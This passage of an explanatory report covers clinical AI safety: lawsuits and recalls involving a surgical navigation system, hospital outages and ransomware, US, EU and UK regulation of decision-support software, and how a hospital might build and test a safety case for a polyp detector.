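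Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph, who had her operation in June 2022, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon. Donna Fernihough, who had hers in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations in either suit.

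Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but didn't design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries. It says the FDA reports are evidence only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. That is a fair account of what such reports can establish, but they aren't evidence that the system worked properly either.

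Court records show that even Ralph's own side was unsure what caused her stroke. Before she sued, she asked to question Acclarent about three possibilities: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nerves, and a defect in the device, particularly its AI. Her lawyer said the surgeon's records showed that he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024), Justice Walker's opinion for the appeals court, held that Ralph had not shown why she needed this testimony before suing. The court made no finding about whether AI had contributed to her stroke.

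The same surgeon performed both operations and may have used similar equipment and methods each time. The two strokes are therefore weaker evidence about the device than strokes in patients of two unconnected surgeons would be.

According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Tracking an instrument is a separate task that a navigation system has to perform with or without AI, so a wrong position on the screen could come from a badly calibrated instrument or a fault in ordinary software.

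Recall records confirm that TruDi equipment has had such faults. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), a copy of an FDA record, describes a recall of 1,543 suction instruments whose incorrect calibration could have led to carotid artery damage. RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) covers 1,198 adapters that could make the system inaccurate when used with certain versions of another part.

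A third recall did involve software, because after an update the system could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as a "software design change" and doesn't mention AI. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed a corrected version. None of these records connects a fault to the two strokes.

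AI might still have contributed. New software could have interfered with the tracking, or a wrong label on the anatomy could have misled a surgeon who knew where his instrument was. To find out, investigators would need the patient's scans, the software version and any recorded instrument positions, and would have to repeat the calculation with the AI features on and off. A judge has restricted access to material in both cases, so outsiders can't do this.

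The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, created its entry on the allegations in Ralph's case on 28 March 2026, nearly four years after her operation and about seven weeks after Reuters published its story. Catalogues that depend on news coverage can usefully describe individual cases, but the number of entries mostly reflects what journalists have investigated.

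### When hospital systems go down

An outage is easier to notice than a wrong position on a screen. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world. No attacker was involved. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to look for hospital services that had stopped responding, and found downtime at 759 US hospitals.

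The researchers detected disruptions in nearly 1,100 services. They classed 58.5% as non-clinical or of unknown purpose, leaving about 450 with an identified clinical role. Their method could detect that a service was unreachable, but not whether nurses had paper copies of what they needed or whether any patient was harmed.

Ransomware outages usually last longer than those caused by a bad update. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* cites an estimate that hospitals forced into downtime by an attack remain in it for more than 24 days on average. According to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, the annual number of attacks on US health care organisations more than doubled between 2016 and 2021, and nearly 75% of those on hospitals affected patient care. Hospitals diverted ambulances, lost access to electronic systems and delayed scheduled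 treatment.

The effects on patients' health are harder to measure. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes a study by Pham and colleagues, which found that at hospitals near one under cyberattack, the share of patients who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%.

Ambulance diversions and crowded emergency departments could well have caused deaths there, but the size of the fall in survival, from 40% to 4.5%, calls for caution. The numbers may be very small, since one survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%. A starting rate of 40% is also unusually high for cardiac arrests outside hospital, which most patients don't survive, so some fall would have been likely without any attack.

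The WannaCry attack of 2017 involved many more patients. It infected more than 80 NHS hospitals in the UK, which diverted ambulances, cancelled operations and delayed cancer care, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, which mainly studied a different question, found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7 points higher that year (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 11.1).

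WannaCry is unlikely to have caused all of that difference. On such indices, 100 usually means that deaths matched the expected number. If this one worked that way and covered the whole year, 7 extra points would equal nearly four weeks of expected deaths. The disruption lasted about one week, so deaths that week would have had to reach almost five times their normal level to account for the whole difference. Hospitals with old, vulnerable computers may have had other problems that raised their mortality.

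*Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a 2019 attack that locked an Alabama hospital out of its computers for eight days. A lawsuit alleged that staff lost access to the fetal heartbeat display that would have warned a doctor that the umbilical cord was around a baby's neck. The baby suffered severe brain damage and died nine months later. The suit claimed that a caesarean section could have prevented the death. This remains an allegation, but clinicians who rely on AI alerts to tell them when to act may similarly fail to act if an outage cuts off those alerts.

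### Losing the AI with everything else

These studies concern hospital computers in general, so a hospital can't use their figures to estimate how many patients would be harmed if it lost an AI tool. In a ransomware attack, doctors may lose laboratory results, old scans, medication lists and messages all at once. Any resulting harm comes from the combined loss, and losing the AI tool may account for little of it.

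Experiments that withdraw only the AI probably understate how badly clinicians would do in a real outage, because an outage can also cut off other information. Norway's endoscopists worked without CADe but still had everything else. A ward doctor who loses the sepsis score because the records system is down may also lose the white cell counts and yesterday's notes. Unaided skill would help her recognise a patient who is getting worse, but it can't replace a missing blood result.

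When AI software becomes unavailable, staffing may matter as much as clinicians' skill. In the Swedish breast screening trial, AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. If a hospital cut its staff to match and then lost the software, the remaining radiologists would have to do nearly 80% more reading to return to standard screening, and could be unable to keep up even if they were as skilled as ever.

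In the CrowdStrike outage, one supplier's mistake affected hundreds of hospitals on the same day. The same could happen with AI if many clinics send their cases to one company's model, as Penda's clinics in Kenya did with GPT-4o. When only one hospital loses its systems, it can send patients elsewhere. If its neighbours rely on the same model, they will lose the model's help too, just as the extra patients arrive.

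Ransomware attacks also show that criminals regularly get into hospital networks, and that access is part of what someone would need to falsify a scan or a risk score. The attacks don't show that anyone has used the access that way. Falsification would also be harder to detect, because ransomware attackers have to tell the hospital about the attack to demand a ransom, while someone trying to cause a wrong diagnosis would need to go unnoticed.

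If a falsified score harmed a patient, the hospital might record the harm as a missed diagnosis or a software malfunction. A lack of confirmed cases in incident databases would therefore be weak evidence that no one has manipulated a clinical AI. To tell an attack from an accident, investigators would need to compare the data the model received with the original readings, which is possible only if the hospital has kept both.

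LLM errors are even less likely to appear in MAUDE, because it covers medical devices and most chatbots that doctors consult are not authorised as devices.

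## What regulators ask developers and hospitals to show

US law excludes much clinical decision support software from the category of medical devices, so companies can sell it without FDA review. Whether a tool is excluded depends partly on whether a clinician can check its output.

Congress created the exemption in 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

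1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

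FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, applies the criteria to dozens of examples.

| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marks abnormalities on an image | Device | Analyses an image |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device | Gives a specific output for an urgent decision |
| Ranks treatment options for a patient's type of arthritis | Exempt, if the doctor can review the basis | Offers options based on the record |
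| Predicts the risk of future heart problems | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | Gives one output, but only one is clinically appropriate |
| Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours | Device | Too urgent |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | Works from the findings, not the image |

CADe and sepsis alarms therefore remain regulated as devices, while software that suggests a diagnosis from symptoms and test results may be exempt. General-purpose chatbots usually don't count as devices, because the legal definition depends on what the maker intends the product to do, and their makers don't sell them for diagnosis.

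How FDA treats software that drafts clinical notes is less clear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA has previously classed some documentation software as administrative, in which case it wouldn't need to meet the four criteria.

### What happened to automation bias in the guidance

FDA replaced the 2022 version of the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction. Commentators disagree about whether the revision removed the discussion of automation bias. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* says FDA removed it, while Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* says FDA still highlights the problem.

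FDA moved its discussion of automation bias and cut part of it between the 2022 and 2026 versions of *Clinical Decision Support Software*. In 2022, FDA treated automation bias mainly as a reason for software to fail Criterion 3. In the 2026 version, the definition and the warning about urgent decisions appear under Criterion 4. FDA dropped a warning that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. It also dropped a statement that any risk score for a specific disease counts as a specific output, which had made software that produces such scores a device.

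Moving the discussion makes little difference to urgent tools, because software that fails any one criterion is still a device. The cuts matter more than the move. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, which is fair for a sepsis alarm but understates the change for developers of long-term risk scores.

The new policy on single answers is also somewhat circular. It covers software that names one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but the software's own analysis may have ruled them out. If that analysis is wrong, the doctor sees one confident, incorrect diagnosis, which is the situation the deleted warning described.

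### Relying on the clinician's review

To meet Criterion 4, FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, what data it uses, and how they built and validated it. For each patient, the software should also show relevant information, such as missing or corrupted data. FDA says some developers may also need to test whether users can review the basis for the software's recommendations in practice.

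In one of FDA's examples, a developer trains software on 100,000 cases from ten sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The software is a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, the make-up of its data or the main reasons for each recommendation. If the developer disclosed all of this, the same software could become exempt, even though it would be no more accurate.

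Disclosing the information a clinician needs to review a recommendation may not ensure that she reviews it well. In the experiments with planted errors, flawed advice misled even AI-trained physicians, and explanations sometimes made errors harder to catch.

FDA's recommendations may still help despite these experiments, which mostly tested explanations and wrong advice. A notice that today's blood result is missing, by contrast, gives the doctor a specific reason for caution. The traffic-light trial also found that some cues help. But the exemption replaces FDA's review with the clinician's, and developers can claim it without measuring how many errors clinicians catch.

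FDA has limited freedom to ask for more, because Congress wrote the criteria. The regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson argued in BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* that the 2022 guidance had already gone beyond the law by treating time-critical software as a device. The law does let the health secretary bring exempt software back under device rules, after public comment, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

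### What FDA requires of devices

Most AI devices reach the US market after the developer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no clinical trial. Other duties apply after the sale.

Since 2023, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set cybersecurity requirements for devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Developers must give FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance of security, supply updates and patches, and list the product's software components.

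These duties are better suited to conventional weaknesses, such as an outdated component with a known flaw, than to attacks on the model. A hospital may learn from the component list which language model a product contains, but not that someone has altered the model's weights. Section 524B doesn't name adversarial examples or data poisoning, though its general duty to keep a device secure could cover them.

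Section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a developer ask FDA to approve future changes to a model in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, the tests each must pass and the likely effects on safety. If FDA authorises the plan, the developer can update the model within those limits without a new application, so patients aren't left with an outdated model while FDA reviews each improvement. However, tests of the model alone won't show whether clinicians check its output less carefully as it improves.

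Once a device is in use, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA can order further studies of some devices, but no general rule requires hospitals to measure an AI's accuracy on their own patients. Monitoring therefore depends heavily on clinicians noticing and reporting errors.

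FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 addressed AI devices more directly and covered data poisoning and other threats to models. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the agency's aims for the coming year included finalising the guidance.

| US document | Status |
|---|---|
| Cures Act criteria for exempt decision support | Binding law |
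| Guidance on clinical decision support, January 2026 | Final, not binding |
| Section 524B on cybersecurity | Binding law |
| Section 515C on planned changes | Binding law, but a plan is optional |
| Guidance on change plans for AI devices | Final, not binding |
| Rules on reporting deaths, injuries and malfunctions | Binding regulations |
| Guidance on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Draft as of October 2026 |
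| Discussion paper on generative AI devices, August 2026 | Neither draft nor final guidance |

Final FDA guidance influences developers because it describes what the agency's staff expect to see. But a developer can take any other approach that satisfies the law.

In a discussion paper published for comment, FDA (2026) suggests a different way to evaluate generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA would rate a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Testing would resemble how doctors qualify. A device would first have to pass tests of knowledge, safety and communication, and then developers would show that it works in real or realistic clinical conditions. Evidence for the second stage could range from past patient records to a randomised trial.

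FDA's reasoning is that nobody can test every question a user might type. The clinical stage matters because a model can do well alone and still barely help doctors, as GPT-4 did in the trial by Goh and colleagues. A study of past records would not reveal this problem, because no doctor would be using the advice.

### European rules and the delayed AI Act

EU device law has no equivalent of the US exemption for reviewable advice. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software intended to inform decisions about a patient's diagnosis or treatment is generally in Class IIa or higher, so an independent assessor, called a notified body, must review it before sale. The developer must also provide clinical evidence, protect the software against unauthorised access, and collect data on its performance in use.

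The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include software that supports clinical decisions, according to Browne Jacobson's *EU AI Act application for high-risk AI medical devices delayed* (2026). Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, which includes interpreting their output correctly, overriding it and stopping the system. It also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias.

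Awareness is a modest goal, and asking physicians to consider their trust in an AI didn't make them more accurate. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require developers to measure the share they do catch. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but doesn't specify how to establish competence.

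Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and is more specific about attacks than section 524B. Where appropriate, developers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with trained models, and inputs designed to make a model err. Such inputs seem to include prompt injection, although the article doesn't use the term. Developers must also state accuracy levels in the instructions for use.

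These duties do not yet apply to most medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them because many of the technical standards developers need were missing, according to Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The new deadline for AI in medical devices is 2 August 2028. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* gives the old deadline as August 2026, but DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* gives 2 August 2027, which matches the original Act, so the delay is one year. A separate list of high-risk uses has a deadline of 2 December 2027, and IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* notes that this list may include some medical devices. The list names systems for triaging emergency patients, so developers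 of triage software may have to meet the earlier deadline.

A major dispute in the negotiations was whether both laws should apply to the same device. Parliament wanted to move medical devices to a part of the Act under which the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly, but the final deal did not move them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* notes that the deal exempted machinery, but not medical devices, from direct application. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* treats the question as settled.

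The European Commission has separately proposed to revise device law, and Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that this proposal would make the same change, so Articles 14 and 15 would no longer apply directly to AI devices. Parliament and the member states must agree before the proposal becomes law, so developers have to prepare for requirements that the EU might remove before they take effect.

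### Manufacturer and hospital in the UK

The NHS in England has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that deploys it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says the manufacturer's duties include managing clinical risks, keeping safety documents and appointing a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, the adopting organisation must check that the developer complies, consider how staff will use the product and assess the risks itself.

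Splitting responsibility between manufacturers and hospitals makes sense for decision support because over-reliance depends partly on the workplace. A manufacturer can measure how often its sepsis score is wrong, but it can't know that a particular hospital has one doctor covering twelve patients at night. The hospital can plan for this, but it may know little about how the model works, so its assessment depends on what the manufacturer tells it.

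NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but health bodies currently only have to "have regard to" them, so they can depart from them with good reason. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow for a stronger duty to comply and extend it to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers in future revisions of the standards.

The current versions of the standards date from 2018. Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) argues that they suit software with fixed rules, which behaves predictably enough for testing to find its faults. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted mandatory standards to continue, but they thought the standards had gaps in how they handle AI and interactions between systems, and that current enforcement was insufficient.

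Device law applies alongside these standards, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces it. Many AI products are in Class I, the lowest-risk class, in which manufacturers declare their own products compliant. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, an expert commission set up by the MHRA found that this leaves a limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits.

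The commission published 44 recommendations in September 2026. They include continuous monitoring, fines for manufacturers that break the rules, and contracts that set out what the manufacturer and hospital must each do to control risks. The commission's most distinctive idea is staged authorisation, which *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision, and the regulator would grant fuller authorisation once the model had performed well with real patients.

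The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), but this hasn't changed the law. According to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), the MHRA plans to publish draft guidance on change plans by December 2026. It also intends, by spring 2027, to publish a detailed implementation plan and consult on which software counts as a device and how to classify it.

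### Guidance for US hospitals

The US has no national counterpart to DCB0160. The nearest equivalent is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. It covers devices as well as exempt software, which FDA doesn't review.

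The guidance has seven parts: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Hospitals should ask suppliers how they tested a tool, check that it suits local patients, and keep monitoring it after installation.

Local monitoring could have revealed the weakness of the first Epic Sepsis Model sooner. But a small rural hospital may have no one who can do the analysis, and because the guidance is voluntary, hospitals with few resources can skip the monitoring. Sharing the work among several hospitals would help, provided they report each hospital's results separately, since the same model can perform very differently between hospitals.

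### How much to regulate

One argument for lighter rules is that patients miss out while a useful tool waits for approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay access, discourage investment and hand US leadership to other countries. The Chamber represents companies that would benefit from easier approval, but delay does cause harm. In the invented example used earlier, the tool reduced errors even when the clinician checked it poorly, and each year of delay would mean 46 extra errors for every 1,000 cases.

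That calculation assumes the tool is as good as its developer believes. If it were wrong much more often, the same clinician could make more errors with it than without it. Developers' estimates can be too optimistic, as Epic's seem to have been for its first sepsis model. Faster approval helps patients if someone can quickly tell good tools from bad ones.

techUK, a trade body for technology companies, adds that slow compliance can push clinicians and patients towards unregulated alternatives. This is plausible, given how many doctors already consult LLMs that no regulator has authorised. A hospital that waits two years for an approved tool may find that its doctors have spent them using a chatbot on their phones. But the same fact also supports extending some oversight to chatbots that doctors use for clinical advice, so that a developer can't avoid scrutiny by leaving medicine out of its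 marketing.

Those who want stricter rules argue that the present ones assume a product stays the same after approval. HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the UK commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* puts the number of respondents at 761. They chose to take part, so the 73% doesn't represent clinicians or the public in general. The higher rate of recalls in a device's first year is better evidence that approval misses some faults.

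Stricter rules could also protect clinicians. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes a concern that clinicians will become a "liability sink", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. If a developer can legally sell a tool with less testing because a doctor will check its output, the developer saves money and the doctor takes on more of the risk. Requiring developers to show that doctors can catch the tool's errors would correct some of that imbalance.

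Staged authorisation is a sensible compromise because it gives some patients early access and produces evidence that a laboratory test can't. But if hospitals record only the tool's accuracy during the supervised stage, they will learn little about whether clinicians reject its mistakes. Clinicians who know that a tool is on trial may also check it more carefully than they will three years later.

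### No required test of unaided skill

None of the laws, standards or guidance described here requires anyone to test how well clinicians work without an AI tool after months or years of using it. Before release, developers of imaging software often compare doctors' readings with and without AI. This measures how much the tool helps at the start, but not how well the same doctors would read unaided after using it every day.

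Some existing duties come close to requiring a check that clinicians keep their skills. The AI Act requires competent overseers, and a hospital that follows DCB0160 could list loss of skill as a hazard and decide to measure it. The UK commission recommended that healthcare providers train staff to use AI, and clinicians told the commission that a lack of such training increases the risk of automation bias, as Patient Safety Learning reports. But training clinicians to use a tool is different from checking that they can still do the work without it.

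A legal requirement would be hard to apply to individual clinicians. Suppose an endoscopist's unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28% to 22%, about the size of the drop in the Polish study. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual level of statistical significance, a hospital would need roughly 800 of her unaided colonoscopies from before she started using the software and another 800 from after. Regulators could more realistically require pooled results from a whole department or several hospitals. In radiology, hospitals could test individuals more easily by having them read, without AI, a set of stored scans with known diagnoses.

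## How to build and test a case that a tool is safe and secure in use

A hospital can go further than the law requires by building a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use and setting. The hospital starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. For example, "This polyp detector is safe" could be narrowed to "In our hospital, this version of the software marks at least 95% of the adenomas that our endoscopists remove," which staff could check within months.

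The argument has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a supplier's software marked 97% of polyps in a trial. That is good evidence of how it will perform at another hospital only if the hospital's patients, cameras and bowel preparation are similar to those in the trial. A safety case writes this assumption down so that people can dispute it.

Safety cases are common in other industries, and medicine has some experience with them. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that the FDA asked infusion pump makers to submit safety cases for approval.

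### Two methods from York

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the University of York's method for assuring models that learn from data. In its six stages, developers decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the model, turn them into measurable targets, justify the data, train the model, verify it on new cases and integrate it into the wider system. Each stage comes with a template for the argument.

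In their cancer screening example, the target accuracy depends partly on how much a clinician checks the output. This is reasonable, but it makes the case for the software depend on a claim about the clinician. If a hospital accepts software that finds 90% of polyps because an endoscopist is also looking, it needs evidence that the endoscopist finds most of the other 10%. AMLAS tells developers to consider automation bias, but it covers only the machine-learning component. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that such methods don't fully address how clinicians and AI interact.

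York's other method covers the whole system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the main claim into two parts. The system must be safe in the conditions it was designed for, and it must remain safe outside them, including when a person takes over. For a polyp detector, the second part would cover a badly prepared bowel and a day when the software is down.

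SACE is meant for autonomous systems, which it defines as systems that make decisions free from direct human control. A polyp detector doesn't fit that definition, so a hospital would have to adapt the guidance. SACE also covers only work done before a system enters service, so the hospital has to plan its own monitoring.

### What published healthcare cases include

The closest published example is *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025). It concerns software from the company Paige that marks and grades suspected cancer on biopsy slides. Regulators had already authorised the software's cancer detector, so the team looked for hazards that arose from how one NHS hospital used it.

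The team mapped each step from biopsy to diagnosis and asked what would happen if an output were missing, unintended, early, late or wrong. They identified eight hazards this way, such as a missed cancer on a slide or a delayed result. For each hazard, they listed causes and controls and rated its likelihood and severity.

One risk came from how the hospital protected patients' privacy. Its systems removed patients' identities before sending slides to Paige's software and matched the results to patients afterwards, so a mismatch could attach one patient's result to another's slides. To prevent this, the hospital's system created a unique link to each patient's results. Jia and colleagues think regulators had probably considered mismatches in general, but that studying a hospital's workflow can reveal more specific causes.

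The analysis is weaker where it relies on the pathologist. For seven of the eight hazards, the controls include instructions that the pathologist should make the final decision. For the eighth, delayed output, they include going back to reporting without AI. These controls depend on pathologists who check carefully and can still work unaided, yet the list of hazards doesn't include over-reliance or loss of skill.

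Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. They defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving a patient with low blood pressure little or no fluid and no drug to raise it. In past records, clinicians made one of these four in 21,489 of 984,269 decisions. The original model would have made one 20,079 times. After the researchers retrained it with penalties for these decisions, the number fell to 18,929.

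This shows that a team can turn a clinical hazard into a requirement and train a model to meet it better. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the researchers counted the dangerous decisions in the same data they used for training. Clinicians may also have had good reasons for their decisions that weren't in the records. No doctor used the advice, so the study didn't test whether doctors would have caught the remaining 18,929 dangerous decisions.

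### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

People who write a safety case usually want the system to be used, so they may look for evidence that supports it and explain away the rest. The 2018 paper on practitioners lists this confirmation bias among researchers' criticisms of safety cases, along with poor handling of uncertainty. Two of the seven people who wrote the prostate case worked for Paige. Their knowledge of the software was probably essential, but they were not well placed to be its only critics.

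The best remedy is to have someone else try to prove the case wrong. AMLAS requires verification to be sufficiently independent of development, with the verification data kept from the developers. A hospital could extend this to the whole argument by asking a clinician and a security specialist from another hospital to review it. The reviewers should see the raw results and be able to delay the launch. Two hospitals could review each other's cases to save money, though they might be too lenient with each other.

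The hospital should also decide what would count as failure before it sees any results. If its managers hoped detection would rise by eight points and it rises by only two, they could easily persuade themselves that two was what they had wanted, unless they had set a threshold in advance.

Independent challenge is especially important for security. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) reports a notable lack of quality checks in the literature on security assurance cases, which are like safety cases but deal with attacks. A long document full of evidence can therefore look convincing even if nobody has tested its reasoning.

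### Five claims about a polyp detector

A hypothetical hospital has ten endoscopists who do 4,000 colonoscopies a year. It wants to claim that its CADe software makes colonoscopy better for its patients without exposing them to unacceptable risk from errors, attacks or downtime. That claim depends on five narrower ones.

| Claim | Main test | Result that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The software works on local patients | Silent running | It fails to mark many confirmed adenomas |
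| Endoscopists do better with it than without it | Randomised comparison and earlier records | Detection is no higher than before installation |
| Endoscopists catch its errors | Planted errors in recorded video | They miss more unmarked polyps than when they work unaided |
| The hospital resists or contains attacks | Access controls and red-teaming | A tester alters the software and nobody notices |
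| Care stays safe when it is off | Unaided sessions and downtime drills | Unaided detection falls below an agreed limit |

**The software works on local patients.** In silent running, which AMLAS calls shadow deployment, the software analyses live video but shows the endoscopist nothing. Staff later check whether it marked each adenoma that she removed and a pathologist confirmed. They should agree beforehand how long a box must stay on the screen to count, because a box that appears for a single frame wouldn't help the endoscopist.

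Silent running can't reveal polyps that both the software and the endoscopist missed. It also can't show whether a mark was correct when only the software marked the spot, because the endoscopist won't have removed any tissue there. Experts can review the video of those marks, but without a tissue sample they will sometimes be wrong. The hospital should report results separately for each type of camera and for patients with poor bowel preparation, since a good average could hide poor results with one camera or in those patients.

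**Endoscopists do better with the software.** The hospital could test this by switching the software on for a randomly chosen half of patients. It would need about 520 patients in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the adenoma detection rate (ADR) from 28.4% to 36.5%, which matches the average gain in earlier trials. Detecting a rise of only four percentage points would take about 2,070 in each half.

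This comparison would exaggerate the software's benefit if endoscopists had become less careful when working without it, as may have happened in Poland, so the hospital also needs the ADR from before installation. Better still, the hospital could introduce the software to endoscopists in random order and use those still waiting to measure how much detection is changing for other reasons. It should also count advanced adenomas and needless removals, since a higher ADR might come entirely from finding more tiny growths.

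To test whether endoscopists catch the tool's errors, staff can take recorded colonoscopies with confirmed polyps, delete some of the boxes the software drew around suspected polyps, and add others around harmless folds. Endoscopists then watch the clips and say where they see a polyp. They should also watch comparable clips without the software, to show whether they miss an unmarked polyp because it is hard to see or because they expected a box.

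The hospital shouldn't do this with real patients, because an endoscopist who believes the software is on might miss a polyp whose box someone had deliberately hidden. Recorded video is safer but less realistic, because she can't move the camera to look behind a fold. She also knows it is a test and may search harder than usual.

The planted errors should be errors the software made during silent running. If it tends to miss flat polyps, which people also find hard to see, deleting boxes from large, obvious polyps would make the endoscopists look much better at catching its errors than they are. If they catch 70 of 100 planted misses, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 78%. The range would be wider if a few people watched most of the clips.

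A tool that explains its answers well still needs this test. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes adding evidence about explanations to NHS safety files, including how usable clinicians find them, but clinicians can find an explanation clear and still reach the wrong answer by following it.

**Care stays safe when the software is off.** A downtime drill should begin with someone switching off the software during an ordinary working day. Staff then check that the normal video still reaches the screen, that everyone knows the software is off, and that someone has the authority to postpone procedures. A second drill, done on paper, should assume that the hospital has also lost its patient records, as it might in a ransomware attack.

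Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that health IT leaders now design an AI tool's off switch before launch. A hospital can then stop a faulty tool quickly, but it still needs to know how well its endoscopists work once the tool is off. At a summit on AI in health care, Eric Poon, Duke Health's chief health information officer, said that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI isn't there, according to Tanner. Discomfort doesn't show a loss of skill, but it is a good reason to measure endoscopists' unaided detection.

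### How many cases the hospital needs

A run of cases without failures can't show that the failure rate is zero. If each case has a probability p of failure, the chance of n independent cases with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

To claim a failure rate under 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. If it plans from the start to allow one failure, it needs about 4,700 cases.

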